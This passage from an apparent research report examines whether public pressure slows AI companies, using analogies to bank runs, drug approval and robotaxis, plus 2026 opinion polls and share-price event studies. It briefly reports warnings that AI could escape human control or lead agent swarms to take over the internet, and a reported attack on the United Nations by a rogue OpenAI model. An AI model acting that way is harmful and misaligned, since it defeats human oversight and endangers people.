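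They also followed the run hour by hour, and sometimes minute by minute. Share prices fell soon after negative tweets, and fell more when the tweets came from people in the start-up world, who were probably depositors. Because the tweets came first, it is hard to argue that they were only reactions to falling prices. But depositors were also talking by phone and private message, and a tweet may sometimes have repeated news that was already moving the market.

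A bank run is almost entirely what Hirschman called exit, with no voice. Each customer withdraws money alone and out of self-interest, and nobody is asking the bank to change its policy. The money may be gone before the managers have drafted a reply.

### Drug approval: pressure for speed and for safety

Takeovers and pay have little to do with safety. New medicines are a closer comparison, because approving a drug too early can kill people and so can approving it too late. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), treats each review as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence. In a simplified version of his model, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when

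cost of waiting another month > chance of finding a serious problem × damage from approving a drug with that problem

Suppose another month of review has a 2% chance of revealing a serious problem with a drug, and approving a drug with such a problem would do 100 units of damage to the FDA's reputation. The extra month then prevents an average of 2 units of damage. The agency should wait if complaints from patients and the press about the delay would do 1 unit of damage, but approve the drug if they would do 3. If a scandal over another drug doubles the damage from a mistake to 200 units, the month prevents an average of 4 units, so the agency should wait even if the complaints would still do 3.

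Carpenter tested the model on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more press coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. He measured coverage of the disease because it is less likely than coverage of the drug to depend on how a particular review is going. Serious diseases may attract both journalists and quick reviews, which could also explain the link between coverage and approval times. Carpenter controlled for the severity of the disease, but this can't capture everything that makes a new treatment seem urgent.

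The effect of publicity is easy to overstate when a policy change soon follows. On 11 October 1988 the AIDS campaign group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Ten days later the agency published new rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest can hardly have caused the rules in ten days, and a White House task force had already asked for them in August. Years of earlier campaigning by patients may well have helped.

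Carpenter argues in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that pressure for speed can also favour established companies, even if the regulator has no wish to help them. Once patients have one drug for a disease, they have less reason to demand a second, so the FDA can take longer to review it. The company with the first drug then has the market to itself for longer.

Rushing to meet a deadline can make decisions less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a legal deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline approvals. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to about 28. FDA officials also disputed the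 underlying data. Deadlines are a different kind of pressure from publicity, but an impatient public could plausibly rush reviewers in a similar way.

Drug scandals have pushed in the opposite direction, with longer-lasting effects. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market despite repeated pressure from the company seeking to sell it. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which had been struggling in Congress, became law in revised form that October. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval when the FDA failed to object in time.

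Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress acted again, passing a 2007 law that let the FDA require further safety studies and new warnings after a drug had gone on sale. The agency approved 36 new drugs in 2004 and 20 in 2005, but the drop is weak evidence that reviewers became more cautious, since the number of approvals depends heavily on how many applications companies submit.

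Campaigns by patients often affect one disease or one drug, while a scandal can lead to a law that covers every drug. But AIDS campaigners also helped bring about permanent routes to faster approval. The thalidomide scandal also broke when a reform, Kefauver's bill, was already under consideration, much as one was in the European Parliament at the time of Snowden's revelations.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant helped to stop another plant, at Shoreham on Long Island, New York. Long Islanders had broadly supported the plans for Shoreham, but after the accident, campaigners shifted the argument from energy to safety and emergency planning. Costs kept rising, and the Long Island Lighting Company eventually abandoned the project.

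### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California allowed two robotaxi companies, General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

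Cruise's early public statements left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in every other city, although California had no power there. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, nine other senior people lost their jobs in December, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

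Public attention was only part of the cause. The regulator acted on evidence that most of the public had not yet heard about, and it would have had good reason to act without press coverage. The nationwide pause is easier to attribute to publicity, because nobody had ordered it and Cruise said it wanted to rebuild public trust. But Cruise also had a dangerous fault to fix, and it soon recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

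Waymo carried on after a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set one of its cars on fire in February 2024 and videos of the burning car spread around the world. Three weeks later a state regulator approved the company's plan to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. By the end of October Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. The fire had not revealed a fault in its cars or a dishonest account by its managers.

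General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The scandal had removed Cruise's managers and left Waymo, the other established company, with much less competition. Waymo might have pulled ahead anyway, since it had a rich parent company and a good safety record, but losing its main rival in San Francisco probably helped.

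### What carries over to AI companies

Many of these studies measure pressure through shareholders, whom founders with voting control can ignore for longer than an ordinary board can. The Russian study is a better guide to a company like Anthropic, because many Russian companies also had controlling owners whom small investors could not remove. Press coverage could still affect those companies through foreign investors and regulators. An AI company that needs outside money for computing power is similarly exposed to investors, but its exposure to regulators depends on those regulators' powers.

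AI researchers with scarce skills resemble Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors in that each can do serious damage by leaving and is more likely to leave if others seem to be going. But a depositor who waits a day may lose her savings, while a researcher who waits a week usually loses nothing and may forfeit shares by resigning. A staff revolt should therefore build more slowly than a bank run, unless a rival offers everyone jobs or a valuable share sale is at risk. A revolt also leaves the company time to negotiate, which Silicon Valley Bank did not have.

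The takeover studies suggest that a detailed account of a model's faults would influence managers more than a large number of angry posts, but the effect may be weaker at AI companies. A merger that loses money hurts the manager's own company, so she has a strong reason to cancel it. If she learns that a model is riskier than she thought, most of that risk may fall on other people, while her company bears the cost of a delay.

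There are too few AI companies to repeat these studies on them. Cookson and colleagues needed thousands of deals to detect a change of 0.64 percentage points. With fifty AI releases and the same rate of withdrawal, the typical error in the estimate would be about 2.7 percentage points, four times as large as the effect. Researchers could detect only very large effects, and a single unusual company could produce an effect that large.

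The small number of competitors also limits how much caution a scandal can produce. The FDA can hold every drug maker to the same standard, so a company that has to run another trial knows its rivals will face similar demands. When Cruise stopped its service, passengers in San Francisco could use Waymo instead. If one AI company withdraws a model, its customers can likewise move to a rival's, and the industry may not slow down. To slow the whole industry, a scandal would have to lead to a rule that binds every company, as thalidomide did for drug makers.

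## Opinion polls and survey experiments on AI speed and safety

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics implies that public attention will slow AI development only if voters want more caution than managers do. American polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do. Far more people think AI is developing too fast than too slowly, and large majorities say they would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. There is much less evidence that many of them would change their vote or switch chatbots over the issue.

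### The pace of development

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people online how they felt about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing". A month later, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a similar question for *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked in early May and again, in slightly different words, three weeks later. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

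| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

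The six-point fall in YouGov's "too fast" share over three weeks probably comes from people who were unsure, since the three answers add up to 100% in the first poll and only 88% in the second. Among those who picked one of the three answers, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly. Differences of a few points between pollsters are therefore poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind. In every poll, though, more people said "too fast" than "too slow", by eight to one in the AP-NORC poll and by more than thirty to one in Pew's.

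People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with testing models. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Another month of safety tests would not protect the truck driver's job, so a lab could become considerably more cautious and still leave many people who think AI is moving too fast dissatisfied.

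### Safety rules that slow development

The public also favours safety rules when pollsters mention that the rules could slow AI down. In a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in April and May 2025, 80% of adults said the government should keep its safety and data-protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". That included 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

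These questions are a weaker test of support than they appear, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may see slower development as a second benefit of the rules. A stronger test would name something the respondent might lose, such as earlier access to a new medical treatment or a cheaper subscription. Support would probably fall, but with 86% in favour and 9% against, it could fall a long way and still be a majority.

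Majorities also want the rules to be compulsory. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Adopting a safety framework that the company can rewrite at any time does not by itself meet either demand.

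### How wording changes the answers

Two Fox News polls, a month apart, may show how mentioning China affects answers about the pace of AI. In December 2025, registered voters chose between a careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one (Balara, 2025). The question in the other poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, did not mention China. Six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow.

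Support for speed was about three times as high when the question mentioned China, but the December poll also had no middle option, so voters who were content with the current pace had to choose a side. If half of them chose rapid advancement, along with everyone who thought AI was advancing too slowly, support for speed would be about 21% even if mentioning China changed no one's answer.

The age differences are better evidence that mentioning China affected the answers. In December, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than young voters to support forging ahead. When a later question did not mention China, they were more likely than voters under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. Competition with a foreign rival may matter more to older voters. But the December question was about developing AI and the later one was about using it, which could also explain the reversal. To isolate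 the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents in one survey to two wordings that differ only in whether they mention it.

The AP-NORC poll instead asked people to rate each government priority separately. Slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, far fewer than the eight in ten who said the same of human control. So even when the question mentions China, only a minority favors speed. The argument about China may be more persuasive to the officials who would write the rules.

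Wording matters even more for a pause. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. A year later Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose slowing down. People who want slower development will often support a pause if the survey offers no milder option. Campaigners who quote the first survey overstate the demand for a complete stop, and a company that quotes only the 30% hides that 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

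CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Many people seem not to object to the technology itself. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

### Little trust in companies or the government

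Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about how businesses use it. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

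This distrust makes it hard for a lab to calm the public with a promise. It also weakens one way public attention could help incumbent managers, because a chief executive whom three-quarters of the country distrusts can't easily appeal to the public against his own board. He may still have a devoted following among customers or employees, and a company needs far fewer supporters than a politician does.

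Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government that would regulate them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew finding that 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans. Yet Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Voters apparently want the government to act but don't expect it to do so competently. Many would rather give the job to scientists. The Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide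 how advanced AI develops, and technology companies fourth.

### Whether September 2026 moved opinion

On 12 September 2026, after weeks of public alarm about AI, the leaders of four large AI labs endorsed slower development. Quinnipiac asked people before and after this period whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, so its polls should show whether the attention changed people's basic view of AI. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in the poll Quinnipiac published on 30 September.

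The large rise therefore came before the warnings, in a year when no single event dominated. Other concerns about AI also grew that year. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, according to Quinnipiac University's trend data.

Answers to questions about catastrophe may have changed more. Anxiety about AI had reached a new high by 22 September, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). YouGov headlined its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, and it also found Britons increasingly worried that month. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The warnings were about AI escaping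 human control, so they would plausibly affect this fear more than people's expectations for their own daily lives.

Opinion on the pace of development seems to have hardly changed. AP-NORC's 64% in late September is close to Pew's 63% in February. On 16 September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a survey in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The 14-point gap between that result and AP-NORC's less than two weeks later is weak evidence of a surge, because the polls came from different pollsters and AP-NORC sampled all adults, not just voters.

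Democrats and Republicans may be moving further apart on AI's speed even though the overall average is stable. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did. Comparing two pollsters is risky here too, but YouGov's own figures on a related question also diverge over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. President Trump may have influenced Republicans by opposing a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. If the split continues, more attention to the issue could make it harder to pass a law, even though a majority in each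 party still thinks AI is moving too fast.

The September polls ended too soon to show how long any increase in worry lasted. Downs's attention cycle would predict a decline in worry over the following months. The rise in Quinnipiac's figures between 2025 and 2026 looks more lasting, because it was still there six months later.

### Worried voters who keep using AI

AI competes with other issues for voters' attention. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) covers a poll from 2–5 October, only three weeks after the labs' announcement. A voter can sincerely want slower AI development and still choose a candidate because of food prices, in which case a politician doesn't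 lose that vote by ignoring AI.

AI may still be a quieter issue, in Culpepper's terms, than it appears from the polls. But it can reach voters through more familiar issues. Ortutay and Sanders noted that the data centres behind AI had become prominent in major political races, and fear of unemployment could have a similar effect. This kind of pressure might limit where companies build data centres without giving anyone a reason to test a model for longer.

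Most people have not stopped using AI products. About half of American adults used chatbots in Pew's February survey. Quinnipiac University found in March that use had increased while opinions of AI had worsened. In a YouGov poll, also from February, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% must have used AI and had little or no trust in it.

People can use AI and still want its development slowed, just as people who drive every day can support speed limits. A single customer who gives up a chatbot won't slow down a lab, and employers may expect their staff to use AI. But a company that watches its sales more closely than the polls will see little reason to change. Only 23% of respondents in the YouGov poll used AI regularly, and losing these customers would hurt companies most. They probably have a better opinion of the products than the average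 American does, so the people most worried about AI may be the ones who spend the least on it.

### Experiments with warnings

Survey experiments can measure a warning's effect by showing it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest, whereas a poll taken after a warning can't separate its effect from that of other events that week. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) to test the common complaint that talk of extinction draws concern away from problems such as bias and misinformation. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

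The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Quinnipiac found something similar in September 2026: 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

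Random assignment makes this strong evidence about how a headline affects a reader's opinions in the short term, but weaker evidence about the effects of a month of heavy coverage. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so warnings about extinction could crowd out present harms there even if individuals' opinions don't change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considered this possibility and found little support for it, since attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. That analysis came before the much larger wave of attention in 2026.

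Longer arguments are harder to test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, which measured how people's views of the risk changed and whether the change depended on how familiar they already were with the subject. An hour of argument is closer than a headline to what campaigners hope to deliver. But people who choose to attend an evening talk on AI risk are unusual, and some may report a change of mind because they know the organisers are looking for one.

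Neither opinion polls nor survey experiments measure whether people act. To find out whether an open letter causes a boycott, researchers could show it to a random half of a chatbot's paying customers and count cancellations in both halves over the next three months. They would also need to count new subscriptions to rival products, because customers who move from one fast-moving lab to another reduce the first lab's revenue without slowing the industry. Asking people whether they would join a boycott would be a poor substitute, since they can say yes without giving anything up.

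### From public opinion to the boardroom

In polls, the American public clearly leans towards caution. This preference appears in both parties and under several question wordings, and it predates the September warnings. If companies simply followed public opinion, public pressure would slow them down. If public spectacle nevertheless favours speed, it is probably because the people applying the pressure want something different from the average adult, or because the companies need them more.

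Polls of the public can't show which of these groups a board listens to. Researchers would need to study directors, executives, investors and lab staff to find that out. Surveys of AI experts are the closest to such a study, since some experts work at the labs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make experts more cautious, but those who were already worried may have read more about it. Even a reliable survey of experts' beliefs wouldn't show what they would do if their employer ignored them.

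Researchers could test the effect of public pressure directly by giving directors the same evidence about a model's risks and asking whether they would release it. Some directors, chosen at random, would also be told that two-thirds of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, others that a critical post has reached ten million people, and others that ten senior researchers are threatening to resign. If only the resignation threat changed the directors' answers, opinion polls would be a poor guide to what companies do. Directors might give more responsible answers to a researcher than they would in a real meeting, but that would affect all the groups, so the differences between them would still be informative.

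## Share prices and shareholder votes at AI companies

The directors of a listed company can see how investors react to a safety decision within minutes of announcing it. On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the leaders of four large AI labs endorsed slower development, AI shares fell around the world. The endorsement may not have caused the fall, because oil prices and bond yields were also rising, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs most prominent in the news, had no listed shares. Other boards could still easily have concluded that investors punish caution.

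### Measuring a share's reaction to news

For an event study, such as the one on protests against American companies, researchers take a company's daily returns over several months before the event, work out how they usually vary with the market's, and calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β measures how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and is normally close to zero. The expression in brackets is the return one would expect from the market's movement alone.

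Shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell from $218.29 to $210.96 on 14 September, according to Kearing (2026), in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 3.4%*. The loss was 3.36%, which news reports gave as 3.3% or 3.4%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If α is 0 and β is 1.5, an illustrative figure, the market's fall would explain a loss of 0.84%, leaving an abnormal return of −2.52%. The abnormal return would be −2.80% with a β of 1 and −2.24% with a β of 2.

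Nvidia was worth $5.50 trillion on 8 September, at $228 a share, according to *英伟达股价下跌1%，盘初一度涨超1%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Assuming the same number of shares, the company lost about $177 billion of market value on 14 September, of which about $133 billion was abnormal.

The estimate is probably too small, because Nvidia is a large part of the market. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its own fall would account for 0.34 points of the index's 0.56-point fall, so subtracting the index's return would remove some of the effect the study is meant to measure. An index without AI companies would be a better benchmark.

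A bigger problem is that Nvidia's shares move a lot on ordinary days. If they typically move 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market (also an illustrative figure), an abnormal move of 2.52% or more, up or down, would happen about one trading day in five. Investors did not rush to trade either, as Kearing puts trading volume at 17% below average. Chip shares had also already had their worst week since 2020 that June, months before the labs' leaders spoke (Amir, 2026, *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020*). Nvidia's fall alone is therefore weak evidence that investors reacted to the leaders' remarks.

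### Winners and losers on 14 September

The pattern across companies is more informative. The table combines closing figures from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) with Korean figures from *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). The figures from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) are from that morning in New York and may differ from the closing prices.

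| Company | Connection to AI | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Choe |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% | Sunil |
| ASML | Chip-making equipment | −6% | The News International |
| Micron | Memory chips | About −5% | The News International |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips | More than −4% | Sunil |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% | The News International |
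| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | Choe |
| SpaceX | Owner of xAI | −2% | Choe |
| Amazon | Data centres | About −1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Meta | AI models, data centres | About +1.4% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | Data centres | +1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | Owner of Google DeepMind | Almost +2% (morning) | Roytburg |

SoftBank's shares also fell because Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to cash in its investment. The News International put the fall at 13%.

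More companies in the S&P 500 index rose than fell, according to Choe, so investors were not abandoning shares in general. Xinhua reported that technology shares fell 1.67% as a group, while health shares rose 1.35% and shares in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell equipment for data centres much more than the companies that buy it. If AI stopped improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and use the ones they already had, so their cash flow would rise. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Either argument could explain why Meta rose. Luria's argument does not easily explain why Amazon fell, because Amazon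 is one of the largest buyers of this equipment.

The labs had not announced a halt to training, and Luria doubted that they were slowing down. Share prices on 14 September would therefore have reflected only a somewhat higher chance of a slowdown. For example, if a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 25%, and investors thought the weekend's news had raised the probability of a slowdown by 10 percentage points, Nvidia's shares should have fallen by 2.5%. A modest fall is compatible with investors expecting a real slowdown to greatly reduce Nvidia's value.

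### Fear of danger or fear of lost growth

Investors had heard a frightening warning several days earlier, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He posted on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026), after the New York market had closed. Before it reopened, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. By 10 September, 100 million people had seen the posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026).

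Investors had three trading days to react to Coxon before the labs' leaders endorsed a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. AI shares should have fallen during those three days if investors feared AI itself, but held up until Monday if they feared only losing growth.

Market reports from those days seem to support the second explanation, since they gave other causes for the falls. The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.64% on 9 September, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed to the prospect of higher interest rates. It fell another 0.68% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.6% as All Three Major Indexes Slip Red* (2026), and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) attributed that fall to oil prices. Shares recovered on 11 September as oil became cheaper, according to ABC News'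 *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026).

Nvidia's share price fits this account less well. It closed at $223.67 on 9 September (Sanders, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Down 2.4%*) and at $218.29 on 11 September, a fall of 2.4%. The S&P 500 rose by about 0.2% over the same two days. If Nvidia's β against the S&P 500 is also 1.5, its abnormal return was about −2.7%. The same calculation gives −2.6% for 14 September, the first trading day after the labs' leaders spoke. Nvidia thus lost about as much relative to the market in the two days before they spoke as on the first trading day afterwards.

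Coxon may not have caused the earlier fall. His posts were public before trading began on 9 September, so investors who thought them important could have sold that day instead of waiting until the 10th. Choe reported that AI shares had been under pressure for some time because people thought they had become too expensive, and shares in fast-growing companies are especially sensitive to interest rates. Two days of ordinary movements could also produce a fall of this size. But Nvidia's share price is not enough to show that investors ignored the warning and reacted only to the promise of a slowdown.

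Even a clear share-price reaction to Coxon would be hard to interpret, because a frightening warning also makes restrictions on AI more likely. An investor who didn't believe the warning might still sell Nvidia shares if she expected Congress to believe it. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown included a new warning, that AI could soon be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet, which gave investors information about both danger and growth.

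The companies whose shares rose on 14 September are better evidence that investors mainly worried about lost growth. An AI catastrophe would hurt Alphabet and health companies as well as Nvidia, but a slowdown in building data centres would mostly hurt the companies that supply them. This doesn't show that investors thought the danger was small. Share prices are a poor measure of that risk, because someone who expects human extinction has little reason to sell shares when she would not be around to spend the money.

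Two weeks later, on 28 September, *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked a fall in American shares to the war with Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. Investors had two reasons to sell that day, so this incident doesn't settle whether they respond to danger from AI either.

### The recovery

The S&P 500 closed at 7,640.82 on 17 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at 7,640 with a Solid 1.17% Gain* (2026), above its 14 September level of 7,619.98. Between those dates, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and the Dow Jones index dropped 631 points, according to Dittman's *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates* (2026).

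By 6 October, the Nasdaq Composite was 4.8% above its level before the labs' leaders spoke. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported record closes for both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, a record intraday price for AMD, and a value of almost $6 trillion for Nvidia. Nvidia had been worth about $5.1 trillion at its 14 September closing price.

Share prices may have recovered because investors decided that the labs would not slow down much, or that a slowdown would matter less than they had feared. But investors had also received good news about demand. Foxconn, which supplies Nvidia, had reported strong results, and AMD's chief executive said that customers still wanted more computing power than the industry could provide. Any board alarmed by the fall had little time to act before prices recovered, though the recovery does not prove that the sell-off was a mistake.

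### Earlier shocks to AI shares

Shares in AI companies have fallen further over news that had little to do with catastrophe. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet lost almost 8% of its market value, or about $100 billion, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably worried about competition too. Google had already said that it would release Bard widely within weeks, and it did so in March, so the fall in Alphabet's shares didn't stop the launch and probably did little to hurry it.

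On 22 February 2024, Google paused its image generator's ability to depict people after it produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on 26 February. The fall came after the pause and so can't have caused it, though the public outcry may well have.

The largest shock came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose model rivalled the best American ones while apparently needing much less computing power. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%, so with the illustrative β of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −12.4%, nearly five times as large as on 14 September 2026. DeepSeek had published the model a week earlier, but investors sold only after its app became hugely popular. Investors don't always react when facts first become public,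 which makes it harder to dismiss Coxon's posts as the cause of a fall two days later.

In all three cases investors appeared to be worried about a company's products or the demand for its chips. A larger study would need many more incidents to find out how they usually respond to danger. The number required for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

(2.8 × typical abnormal movement in a day ÷ average effect)²

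If shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons and the average AI incident lowers a company's shares by 0.5%, researchers would need about 125 incidents to detect the effect reliably. If ten chip companies' shares fall on the same day in response to the same news, that counts as one incident. Many of the most worrying incidents have also involved OpenAI or Anthropic while neither had a public share price.

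### What a fall costs a board

A lower share price can put pressure on a board in several ways. Employees who receive part of their pay in shares become poorer and may look for other jobs. The company also has to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money. To raise $10 billion, it must sell 100 million shares at $100 each, but 111 million at $90. In an ordinary company, a low price also attracts buyers who want to replace the managers, although founders with a majority of the votes can block a takeover.

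The share price falls of 14 September put little of this pressure on the people who had endorsed caution. Nvidia doesn't decide whether Anthropic releases a model, and the fall in Nvidia's shares did not make Anthropic's staff poorer. Shares in Alphabet, which does control a leading lab, rose. SpaceX's shares fell by 2%. At the illustrative β, the market's movement would explain 0.84 percentage points of that fall, and the rest is well within a normal day's movement.

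Investors in chip companies could still lobby against a slowdown, and SoftBank could press OpenAI directly. But a fall in share prices is only evidence that caution costs some investors money, not that a board gave in to them.

### Shareholder votes

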